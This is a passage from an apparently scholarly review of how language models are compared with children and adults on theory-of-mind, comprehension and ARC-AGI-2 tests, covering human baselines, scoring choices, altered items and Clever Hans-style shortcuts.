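Scholl and Leslie (2001) disputed Wellman and colleagues' interpretation in *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis*, replying that the pooled results were useful but brought no progress on what mechanism underlies theory of mind or its development. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. They found a moderate link between success on false-belief tasks and executive function, the set of skills that includes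 holding things in mind and resisting a tempting answer. The link could arise because the tasks demand those skills or because children need them to develop an understanding of belief. Devine and Hughes list both explanations among the competing accounts.

Carlson, Koenig and Harms (2013), in *Theory of Mind*, describe research that links differences in children's performance on these tasks to their language, their pretend play, how their mothers talk about thoughts and feelings, and how they get on with other children. These links connect the tasks to life outside the laboratory. Because the case for crediting an ordinary seven-year-old with theory of mind rests on all of this evidence, a bad score on one difficult test would hardly affect it.

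### The dispute over infants

Psychologists agree that three-year-olds fail the standard false-belief task but disagree about why. Some think that children this young understand false beliefs and fail because the task is too demanding. Besides following the story, a child has to resist naming the place where she knows the object is.

To avoid those demands, researchers measure where infants look. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person reached for a toy somewhere other than where she believed it was. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the result suggested that they expected her to act on her belief, even when it was false. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review the research on how infants reason about other people's goals, knowledge and false beliefs, and other explanations of the findings.

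Toddlers' preferences suggest the same thing. In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), characters opened boxes for someone who wanted a particular toy. When the characters had not seen the toy move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be. That character had apparently meant to help but failed.

Later attempts to repeat the infant studies have often failed, particularly those that measure whether a child looks in advance at the place where someone is about to search. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a large study run across many laboratories, tested whether people look at different places depending on whether a character knows where something is, which is simpler than understanding a false belief. The looks of 703 adults differed as predicted, but those of 521 toddlers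 aged 18 to 27 months did not. The toddlers may have lacked the understanding, or something else may have prevented them from showing it. The study's method differed from Onishi and Baillargeon's, so it doesn't refute their result, but it does make early understanding less certain than it seemed in 2005.

A psychologist who trusts the infant studies will say that the hypothetical three-year-olds understand false beliefs, and one who follows Wellman and colleagues will say that they don't, although both accept the 20% score. Researchers know a great deal about children. If they still can't tell from a score that low whether children understand false beliefs, they are unlikely to be able to tell from a score of 80% whether a model does.

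Some of the failed replications were with adults. Researchers responded by doubting the test, which was reasonable because the other evidence that adults have a theory of mind is overwhelming. If a model failed the same test, readers would be much quicker to blame the model.

### "The theory of mind of a nine-year-old"

The invented model scored between seven-year-olds and adults, so someone might report that it has the theory of mind of an eight- or nine-year-old. People made the same kind of claim about GPT-3 after the early version of Kosinski's study. The claim is harmless if it only means that the model got as many questions right as children that age do, but most readers will take it to mean that the model understands other people about as well as those children do, including in situations the test didn't cover.

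There is some basis for reading so much into a child's score. In an ideal version of Wellman and Liu's scale, a child who passes one task has passed all the easier ones. Five tasks allow 32 combinations of passes and fails, but only six fit the scale, one for each total from zero to five. A child who passes three tasks must have passed the three easiest, so a psychologist can infer from her total alone that she understands ignorance but doesn't yet understand false belief. Real children fit the scale less neatly, but well enough for the total to be a useful summary.

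We can't assume that a model's abilities come in this order, and if they don't, a total of three could be any of ten combinations. The model might pass the tasks on false belief, hidden emotion and different desires but fail the one on ignorance, a profile that doesn't match children of any age. Equating it with a child who scores three out of five would hide this unusual pattern.

A model might acquire abilities in a different order from a child, because a child encounters other people's wishes long before she can read a novel about concealed grief, while a model's training text contains both. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, argue that children build complex abilities on simpler ones, and that models may be unreliable because they lack the simpler ones. They cite models that do well on a task children pass at six or seven but fail one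 that children can pass at three. They acknowledge that their explanation depends on models resembling people closely enough to build abilities in the same way. They also report that disputes over ages have led most researchers to abandon the idea of distinct stages, but not the idea that simple abilities come first.

Even if the order did hold, the age would depend heavily on the details of the test. In Wellman and colleagues' analysis, the odds of a right answer were even at 44 months and nearly tripled with each year of age. On that curve, a score of 80% corresponds to a child just under five. The odds were also 2.27 times as high for Australian children as for American ones, so a model would seem about nine months younger when compared with Australian children. It would seem about seven months younger still if the children took the version with the deliberate trick and the model took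 the ordinary one.

Researchers can test whether a model's abilities follow the same order as children's by giving it many new items at every step of the scale. If it passed the easier steps whenever it passed the harder ones, an age would summarise its results fairly. That wouldn't show that it had developed as children do, because the later steps might be harder for any system.

### The case for adults as the reference group

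Street and colleagues give two reasons for comparing models with adults rather than children. First, the people who talk to these models will mostly be adults, so adult performance is the most relevant standard for a model's social intelligence. Second, adults are a more definite comparison, because the ability to follow nested beliefs is still developing into early adulthood. The researchers don't assume that the same mental processes produce people's and models' scores.

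The first reason is a good one if we want to know how useful a model will be, or how easily people who rely on it will misunderstand each other. A customer who needs an assistant to follow a family quarrel won't be satisfied with one that merely does better than a seven-year-old. But the adult score is then a standard for a job, and a model can fall below that standard and still have the capacity, just as many people can drive but couldn't drive an ambulance.

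The second reason has more to do with capacity. A child's score changes from year to year, so the result of a comparison with "children" depends heavily on their age, as the invented seven-year-olds and three-year-olds show. Adult scores are steadier, but the adult figure still depends on how researchers combine people's answers.

Street and colleagues needed one human answer to compare with each model answer, so they counted a statement as "true" for humans if more than half of the people who saw it said it was true. This is a sensible way to match the two sets of data, but it removes most individual mistakes. Suppose the invented seven-year-olds each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of one another. In a group of a hundred or so, the majority will be right on practically every question. Scored this way, the seven-year-olds would get close to 100% and beat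 the model's 80%, even though no child had done any better. The three-year-olds would get close to zero.

### Borrowing the methods of child research

The strongest argument for looking at research on children concerns its methods more than children's scores. In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) argues that methods from developmental psychology can help researchers find out what underlies a model's behaviour. He compares the task to meeting an alien intelligence for the first time. A scientist would want to know whether the aliens understood other minds or cause and effect, and developmental psychologists have long asked those questions about children, who can't simply explain how they think.

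In a thread the same year, Frank described what this would involve. Researchers should use many items, record many answers to each, vary how they present the task, and explain why the test measures the capacity being studied. They should also include a control task that differs only in not requiring that capacity, as the photograph task does for false belief. He later added that the items should be new to the model. Researchers could follow this advice without knowing how children had scored.

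The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk she gave in 2025. She cites a 2007 study in which babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and almost all the babies then reached for the helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the preference disappeared, so the babies may have just liked the bouncing. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. A 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

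Researchers spent 17 years asking what else could have produced the babies' choices. Comparing the babies' success rate with that of adults or older children would not have helped them find out. Such comparisons would not explain the invented model's answers either. Testing the model on a version of each story in which the character saw everything would be more informative than testing another group of seven-year-olds.

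Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow a method from child research without using children as the standard for judging models. They start from the idea that a demanding task can hide an ability, and ask whether such tasks hide more ability in small models than in large ones. They say explicitly that they don't regard a small model as a young child or a large one as an adult.

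Children's results can still help in designing and interpreting a test. Since nearly all adults understand false beliefs, testing only adults can't reveal whether people who lack that understanding would fail. Young children may lack it, though the dispute over infants makes this uncertain. Three-year-olds usually name the place where the object really is, so a researcher could check whether the invented model's 20 wrong answers also name the real location. If they do, she might suspect that the model loses track of what the character believes and answers from the facts instead. If the errors are mostly in the longest stories, whichever wrong place they name, she would do better to look at how the model handles long texts.

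## Experiments that give models and people the same test

Most experiments that give models and people the same test use adults. Some report that a model reached or passed the human level, and others that models fall well short of it. These conclusions often depend on details such as whether people could reread a text, or how the researchers combined many people's answers into one human score.

### A battery of theory-of-mind tests

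In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to people and to three models in use in 2023: GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. About 50 adults took each test, and each model took each test in 15 separate chats. In total, 1,907 people took part, including those in follow-up experiments. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints (a friend who says it's hot may want you to open the window), "strange stories" that involve things like misdirection, and faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it.

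| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Level with people | Level | Level |
| Irony | Above people | Below | Below |
| Hints | Above | Level | Below |
| Strange stories | Above | Level | Below |
| Faux pas | Below | Below | Above |

People and models got almost everything right on the false-belief test, so it couldn't distinguish between them. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony and hints, but these differences were barely statistically significant, since differences that large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred. Its lead on the strange stories was much clearer.

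Strachan and colleagues also wrote new stories with the same logic as the published ones, in case the models had been trained on the originals. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories, so it probably wasn't just repeating answers from its training data, although the new stories kept the familiar plots.

Fifteen chats with GPT-4 show how much one system's answers vary from chat to chat, whereas the scores of 50 people show how much people differ from each other. The results therefore support conclusions about GPT-4 on these items, but not about language models in general, as the last column of the table shows.

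Testing more models can support broader conclusions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared people with 41 models that anyone can download. It measured how much answers changed depending on what a character, John, knew, which can reveal differences that a near-perfect total score would hide. People's answers changed more than the models' did. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when a sentence began "John thinks" than when it began "John looks in the". The size of this wording effect in people was well within the range found in the models. People might therefore pick up the wording effect from patterns in language alone, but such patterns don't fully account for their sensitivity to what John knows.

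A model can also outscore people on one test of theory of mind but score lower than them across the whole set. In *ToMBench* (2024), people averaged 86.1% across the abilities tested and a version of GPT-4 averaged 75.3%, but a different version of GPT-4 outscored people on false beliefs. The researchers declined to infer human-level theory of mind from that result and said the standard should be robust performance across tasks and abilities.

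### Why GPT-4 did badly on faux pas

In one of Strachan and colleagues' faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 missed questions like this, they nearly always answered that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew.

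The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to work out what Lisa believed. It might have identified both possibilities but been unable to tell which was more likely. Or it might have correctly judged which was more likely but avoided giving a definite answer, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to make claims it couldn't support.

To find out, they asked the models whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time, as the third explanation predicts. GPT-3.5 improved too, but still failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9% of items.

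The speaker never knows in a faux pas story, so a model that always answered "didn't know" would get a perfect score without using the story. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each with three versions in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that she did, or neither. They gave each of 900 new participants one item and tested the models on the same stories.

GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance than when it was neutral, and "knew" more often when the remark suggested knowledge than when it was neutral. It answered that it was unsure in 42 of 90 neutral cases, while people did so in 28 of 303. LLaMA2 gave much the same answers whether the remark was neutral or suggested knowledge. It also reported an offensive remark in every version of every story. LLaMA2 outscored people on the original test, probably because it tended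 to assume ignorance.

GPT-4 made better use of the stories than LLaMA2 did. The original scores nevertheless ranked LLaMA2 above people and people above GPT-4, so anyone who inferred a capacity from them would have attributed it to the wrong model.

GPT-4's low score still shows a difference from people. Most people answered that Lisa didn't know without being asked which possibility was more likely, and GPT-4 often didn't. Strachan and colleagues suggest that people settle on the most likely explanation because they have to act on it. But being less willing to commit to an answer doesn't mean that GPT-4 can't work out what someone believes.

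GPT-4's original answer may not have been wrong. The first draft of the study illustrated the test with a story about an uncle who says he dislikes apple pie when his hosts have just made one. One reviewer, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, thought the uncle might have known what kind of pie it was, as GPT-4's answer had allowed. The uncle might have assumed that his hosts knew his tastes, when they had forgotten. The reviewer added that this had happened to someone they knew, with a banana cake.

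Strachan and colleagues checked and found that people had averaged only 78.40% on that story, the second-lowest score for any item. In the paper, they replaced it with the curtains story, on which people had scored 92.16%. The original story doesn't make clear what the uncle knew, so the "correct" answer is the one most people find natural, much as pqrt is the accepted answer to a letter-string puzzle.

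The other two reviewers disagreed about what the results showed. One thought that GPT-4 passing tests that had been in print for decades told us little, and pointed out that GPT-4 said someone had spoken out of turn even when it was given the question without a story. The other thought that the experiments "conclusively demonstrate theory of mind capabilities at human level". The first wanted to know how GPT-4 had arrived at its answers, while the second gave much more weight to the answers themselves, so adding 50 people to the human sample would not have resolved their disagreement.

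### Nested beliefs

Street and colleagues tested a harder skill, tracking what one character thinks about another's thoughts. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about states of mind and ten about facts. The "order" of a statement is the number of states of mind involved, including the reader's own, so a second-order statement is about what one character thinks or feels, and a sixth-order statement nests five such states.

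The researchers collected 29,259 responses from adults in the UK, each of whom read one story and judged one statement. They counted the majority's answer to each statement as the human answer. They also gave the statements to five models, of which GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM did best.

| Order of statement | People (majority answer) | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 96% | 100% | 100% |
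| Third | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Fourth | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| Fifth | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| Sixth | 82% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% |

The abstract's claim that GPT-4 "exceeds adult performance" at the sixth order is based on very few answers. Each order had only 14 statements, and the researchers tested each one in four conditions, which varied details such as whether the question named "true" or "false" first, for a total of 56 answers per order. GPT-4 got 52 of the sixth-order answers right and people got 46, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and people was at the fifth order, where people got 55 right and GPT-4 got 46.

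People also did worse on the fourth-order statements than on the fifth-order ones, which is strange if nesting is what makes a statement hard. Street and colleagues suggest that a different mental process may take over at the fifth order. Some of the fourth-order statements may also have been hard for other reasons, since GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM did worse on them than on the third-order ones. The researchers looked for anything unusual about those statements and found nothing, but there were only 14, so a few awkward ones could change the score a lot.

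The statements about facts are a useful control because judging them requires following and remembering the story but not inferring anyone's state of mind. People got 97.5% of them right and GPT-4 got 94.3%. Both did somewhat worse on statements about states of mind, so the extra inference seems to have made these harder. Google's LaMDA answered "true" to every statement and scored 50% on both kinds.

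Street and colleagues changed their conclusions more than their data between the preprint and the journal version. In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, they wrote that the best models "have developed a generalised capacity for ToM" (theory of mind). They dropped that claim from the abstract of the journal version, published in January 2026. In the journal version, they still credit GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM with some theory-of-mind abilities that go beyond superficial patterns in text, but they say that models could have other ways of reaching the right answers and that success on true-or-false questions might not carry over to a real conversation.

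### Playing against an opponent

Readers of Street and colleagues' stories only have to judge other people's thoughts, and wrong answers have no consequences for them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play games in which they could earn points by predicting an opponent. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, released in August 2025.

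In one game, the player was an employee who decided each round whether to work or shirk. The employer, an algorithm designed to adapt to what the player expected, decided whether to inspect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from the 67 human players' average. GPT-4.1, an older model, averaged 18.5, far less than people did.

When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it caught up with people, earning 27.8 points a round. Someone who saw only one version of the experiment would conclude that GPT-4.1 was either much worse than people at this game or as good, depending on the version. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do, and the lower score is better evidence of what it does without that instruction.

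Higher earnings didn't always come from better predictions. The same instruction raised the earnings of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Groups of players that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so a player may be able to do better just by becoming less predictable.

The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against three increasingly sophisticated opponents. Sohail and colleagues report that GPT-5 adapted its strategy to each opponent and did better than the 184 people who played. But the people had three seconds to make each choice and had to remember the earlier rounds, while the models received a written history of the choices. GPT-5 could have done better because it reasoned better about its opponent, because it had a better record of what the opponent had done, or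 both. Giving people the written history and more time would help separate these explanations.

Besides looking at points, Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of decision-making to the choices in each round of the employee game. In one model, the player learns only which choice has paid off. In another, the player also tracks what the opponent tends to do, and in a third, the player also anticipates how the opponent will react. The third fitted people's choices best. Two players with the same total can fit different models, so this method provides some evidence about how each player chose, which the total can't.

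### Comprehension questions and rereading

In the studies so far, at least one model performed near the level of adults. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, found that models fell short of that level on a test they considered much simpler. They asked seven models and 400 people questions about short texts made of common words. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. They asked each question several times, sometimes requesting a one-word answer and sometimes allowing an answer of any length.

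As a group, the models did no better than chance, while people got about 90% right. The models were also more likely than people to change their answer when asked the same question again. Dentella and colleagues concluded that current models don't understand language the way humans do, and suggested that the models lack a mechanism for combining grammar and meaning.

The claim about chance is based on an average of seven very different models. GPT-4 got 83% right, the Falcon and Llama 2 models got 66% each, and at least one model did worse than guessing. The average depends on which models the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence about GPT-4 and even weaker evidence about whether a language model could understand such texts.

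Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared GPT-4 with the best people instead. They correctly concluded that the best model was worse than the best humans, since 51 of the 400 people made no mistakes and GPT-4 made some. But the other 349 people also made mistakes. If falling short of the top 51 showed that GPT-4 didn't understand the texts, it would show the same about most of the human sample.

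Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people had scored so well because they could look back at the text after reading the question. They gave the same items to 120 new participants. The half who saw the text and question together averaged 85.2%, while the half who saw the text first and couldn't return to it averaged 73.0%. Falcon and GPT-4 had scored between these two averages on one-word answers, at 76% and 81%.

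If the question is whether people or models are better at working out what a text in front of them means, the fairer comparison is with people who could reread, because a model has the whole text available when it produces its answer. Those people did better than GPT-4, though only by about four points. Goldberg and colleagues regard the version without rereading as the more natural test, because people mainly reread when they haven't understood something the first time. That is reasonable for comprehension in conversation, where a listener can't replay a sentence.

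They also disputed the marking. In 40% of the items, the question was about something people often do to each other, such as kissing or hugging. For example, the test-taker is told that Donna was kissed by Molly and has to say whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, since the text doesn't mention anyone kissing Molly, but a reader might think that Donna probably kissed her back. People gave more unexpected answers on these items, and so did the weakest models, Bard and Gemini. Dentella and colleagues had acknowledged that some people read "kiss" this way, yet they described the models' errors as distinctly non-human, when at least some of them seem to be errors that people make too.

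Two coders rechecked the models' longer answers and judged that the original study had marked 25% of them too harshly or wrongly. Some of these answers gave the unexpected response with sound reasons, and others gave the expected response but also contained an irrelevant mistake.

A later o1-type model from OpenAI got every item right, so the original claim about "current AI models" no longer holds for this test, whichever human score we use. The journal version of the reanalysis, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026), attributes the apparent weakness of models to the task, the marking and assumptions about how well people do. But a perfect score doesn't show that a model has the mechanism Dentella and colleagues thought was missing. They inferred its absence from the errors, and a model might avoid those errors in another way.

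### How researchers define the human score

The dispute over rereading was about how people should take the test. Researchers can also get several very different human scores from the same results.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every puzzle they solved. The research organisation Epoch AI puts average human performance at 60% in its profile of the test, also titled *ARC-AGI-2*, but other ways of counting give higher figures.

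| What the figure counts | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average human score given by Epoch AI | 60% |
| Successful attempts at all candidate grids, including rejected ones | 62% |
| Successful attempts at grids, after the final selection | 66% |
| Successful attempts, with results combined by puzzle | 75% |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

A model that scored 70% would beat people on three of these measures and score below them on two. In May 2025 the choice of measure hardly mattered, because the best systems that Chollet and colleagues listed scored only 3%. It matters a great deal for later claims such as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, which can be true by one measure in the table and false by another.

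The 100% figure is partly a result of how the designers chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some or all of it within two attempts, which excluded puzzles that nearly everyone failed.

Even without that rule, the figure would have been high. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle. Suppose ten people try each one, and each person has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. About 99.8% of the puzzles would have at least two solvers. If each person had only a 30% chance, about 85% of the puzzles still would, so a group can score highly even when each member fails most of the test.

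ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the test, says that its standard for people matches its rules for AI systems, which also get two attempts at each puzzle. This is true for each person, but ten people have up to twenty attempts between them, while a single system has two.

The same kind of pooling makes AI systems look better too. In a 2020 competition on the first version of the test, the best entry solved 20% of the puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues report that 49% of them were solved by at least one entry. The 49% is comparable to a human score that counts every puzzle some person solved.

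Which of these figures to use depends on the question. *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8% of the puzzles in the first version were solved by at least one of the ten people who tried them, and concluded that human intelligence can in principle solve any of them. One success is enough for that purpose, since it shows that a puzzle isn't impossible or badly made. But the LessWrong post reports that online workers averaged 76% on the easier set from that version and 64% on the harder one. Those averages are a much better guide to whether a typical person could do what a model does.

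### Comparisons with children

Kosinski compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds by using results from earlier studies of children, as Hu and colleagues explain. No children took the test he gave the models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the study's purpose wrote 40 new tasks, so GPT-4's score of 75% means it solved 30 of them.

Differences in marking make this comparison harder to interpret. GPT-4 had to answer all 16 questions in a task correctly to get credit, whereas studies of children usually rely on one question about the character's belief and a few control questions. If every question were equally likely to be answered correctly, independently of the others, GPT-4 would need to get about 98% of questions right to solve 75% of the tasks, and a child who got 90% right would solve only about 19%. Answers to questions about the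 same story are not independent, so the true difference is probably smaller, but a six-year-old marked the same way would almost certainly score lower than the earlier studies suggest.

GPT-4's score of 75% and the children's scores come from such different procedures that the age attached to GPT-4 could easily be too high or too low. For example, GPT-4 answered hundreds of questions, far more than most six-year-olds would sit through. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 has a better theory of mind than a six-year-old.

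Van Duijn and colleagues themselves tested 37 children aged seven and eight and 36 aged nine and ten. The tests covered false beliefs, non-literal language, and reasoning about what one person thinks another thinks. How a model compared with the children depended heavily on its training. Street and colleagues note that none of the "base" models, which had learned only to continue text, reached the children's level. Some of the models further trained to follow instructions did reach it.

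This effect was large in Street and colleagues' own results. Flan-PaLM is Google's PaLM with that further training, and they describe the two models as otherwise the same. Flan-PaLM got 84% of the statements about states of mind right, and PaLM got 59%. The extra training may have taught the model to reason about minds. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest something similar, because people who train a model reward it for cooperating, and cooperation requires taking the other person's point of view. But the training may instead have taught the model to answer questions when asked, which let it show an ability it already had. We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing either model with children.

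The choice of items can also reverse a comparison with children. In Stevenson and colleagues' analogy study, Llama-3.1 did better than children of about eight on puzzles that used the ordinary alphabet. On puzzles that used a made-up alphabet of symbols, the children did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, and Llama-3.1 fell behind the children.

### Abilities that appear in the wrong order

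Several studies of models that handle both pictures and text have found a pattern close to the reverse of the order in which children learn. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, sorted tests by when the abilities they require appear in childhood. Models tended to do worse on early abilities, such as understanding that a hidden object still exists, than on ones that develop years later. A model that was simply less advanced than an adult, as a child is, should do best on what children learn first. The best models in Tan and colleagues' study were similarly uneven, with perfect scores in mathematics and near-chance scores on mental rotation.

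These results are a strong reason against giving such a model an age, because a single figure would hide how uneven its abilities are, as it would on the five-step scale of theory of mind. They are weaker evidence that the model lacks the later abilities. A child who did arithmetic perfectly but couldn't tell a rotated shape from its mirror image would be unusual, but we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't do arithmetic.

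The order might be reversed for less interesting reasons. Tests of early abilities may depend more on seeing exactly what is in a picture, while a model may be able to answer many of the later ones from the words alone. The early tests would then be harder for a model whatever it knew about objects. A biased test can also make the order look reversed when it isn't. LLaMA2 did worse than people on hints, which Strachan and colleagues class as one of the less demanding tests, but better than people on faux pas. The follow-up suggested that it did well on faux pas simply because it was inclined to say that the speaker didn't know.

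### Models told to play children

A model's score can also depend on whom it has been told to imitate. Milička and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities to fit the persona they simulate*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer false-belief questions while playing children aged one to six. The models got more questions right when they played older children.

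The models didn't change between these answers. When GPT-4 gave a wrong answer playing a two-year-old and a right one playing a six-year-old, the wrong answer was no evidence that it couldn't solve the task. It may only have been following how its training text portrays two-year-olds. A six-year-old child can also pretend to be a baby and give silly answers, but a two-year-old can't pass a false-belief test by pretending to be six. This is one reason psychologists can treat a real child's age as a guide to what she is likely to understand.

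The result makes it harder to say which score is the model's own. Researchers usually use the score it gets when it isn't asked to play a character, but that condition isn't neutral either. Strachan and colleagues told LLaMA2 that it was "a helpful AI assistant", and companies train their chat models to behave like one. GPT-4's caution about Jill's curtains may have been part of that role.

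## Experiments on whether a model succeeds for the intended reason

Even when a model isn't playing a character, its high score may come from a shortcut. Psychologists who test animals learned to check for shortcuts after the case of Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Melanie Mitchell tells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Observers at first suspected the trainer of giving Hans the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away. A German board studied him in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine.

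In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. People's expressions changed slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps, and he stopped when he saw the change. They did this without meaning to, and Pfungst gave answers away even when he tried not to. According to *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, Hans also responded to head jerks and posture, and he watched the audience as well as the questioner.

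Pfungst's controls were informative because they removed the suspected cue without changing the arithmetic. Asking Hans more sums in the usual way would only have produced more correct answers. A sum is no harder when the questioner doesn't know the answer, so that was a good control. Hiding the questioner's face was slightly weaker, since it might unsettle even a horse that could add. A good altered item for a language model should likewise remove the shortcut and change as little else as possible.

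Researchers still forget such controls. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, describes reviewing an animal study in which one person set out the options, watched the animal choose and wrote down the result, so unintended signals could have influenced any of the animal's choices.

### Small changes to false-belief stories

The early version of Kosinski's study included the story of Sam and the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, so researchers can stop a story mid-sentence and see which word the model rates most likely. When the sentence was about what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

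Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered a test that asks what Sam believes is in a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In one version the bag is transparent. Sam can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't mislead her, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read (98%) and when she had filled the bag and written the false label herself (87%).

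The model passed on a second sentence about the transparent bag, in which Sam is delighted to find the bag because she loves eating something. It correctly gave "popcorn" a higher probability than "chocolate", 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but he later traced it to an extra space in his text that made "chocolate" the likelier word. An extra space shouldn't matter to anyone who is thinking about what Sam can see, so this counts against the model. It is also a reason not to rely on any one item.

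Another of Ullman's changes comes closer to Pfungst's standard. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket. Mark should think it is in the box, because he put it there, but the model gave "basket" a probability of 99%. Tracking Mark's belief is no harder than tracking John's, but a model that had only learned that people in these stories look in the wrong place would make this mistake. The item isn't perfect, because the altered story also says that neither man knows what happened while they were away, and a hasty reader might think that includes the move. When the prompt was about where Mark would look, the model was much less sure, with 54% for the basket and 43% for the box.

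Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a long run of successes. If a machine gets a hundred products such as 3 × 7 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't average the results and call it more than 99% successful at multiplication. This argument is convincing when the failures occur where a suspected shortcut, such as a memorised times table, would fail. But a stray error isn't always decisive, since a careful adult who gets sixty of a thousand problems wrong can still multiply.

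Ullman didn't give the altered stories to people, because he assumed that even children understand the principles involved. He accepts that some of the failures may have little to do with beliefs. In one version the cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box, where John would see it as he came in. A model that got this wrong might have misunderstood the scene, or the word "on".

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) turned Ullman's changes into 183 questions about 40 stories. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the questions about beliefs right on the original stories about moved objects, and 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move. It got none right when the containers were transparent, or when the object was on them instead of in them.

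An older GPT-3 model did much better than GPT-4 on those last two changes, scoring 66.7% for transparent containers and 71.4% for objects on top. It probably didn't understand beliefs any better. The character in these altered stories can see where the object is, so a model that ignores beliefs and names the real location will be right. That habit gives the wrong answer in the original stories, where the newer models did better. Altered items can therefore have shortcuts of their own. Requiring a model to solve the original and altered versions of each story would rule out both habits, and Shapira and colleagues recommend scoring questions in pairs for a similar reason.

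They also suggest why GPT-4 might have failed on stories that seem easier than the originals. Writers rarely mention things that make no difference, and companies train models to be helpful, so a model may assume that every detail matters. If a story says that Sam reads the label on a transparent bag, that detail could lead a reader to think the label will fool her.

The usefulness of an altered test depends heavily on the quality of the alteration. In the earlier example with invented pass rates, when models could use shortcuts, a pass raised the probability of the capacity from 0.5 to only 0.60. Suppose that 80 of the 100 capable models pass an altered version and only 15 of the 100 others do. A pass now raises the probability to 0.84. But if the new wording also confuses capable models, so that only 40 of them pass, a fail lowers the probability only to about 0.41. A fail then provides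 almost no useful evidence, although a pass still does.

Kosinski's later controls, in which the character knows the truth, are also altered items, and GPT-4 solved 75% of his tasks with those controls included. This seems hard to reconcile with its scores of zero. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 could use a plain statement that Sam had looked inside the bag, but often failed to infer what a person can see through clear plastic.

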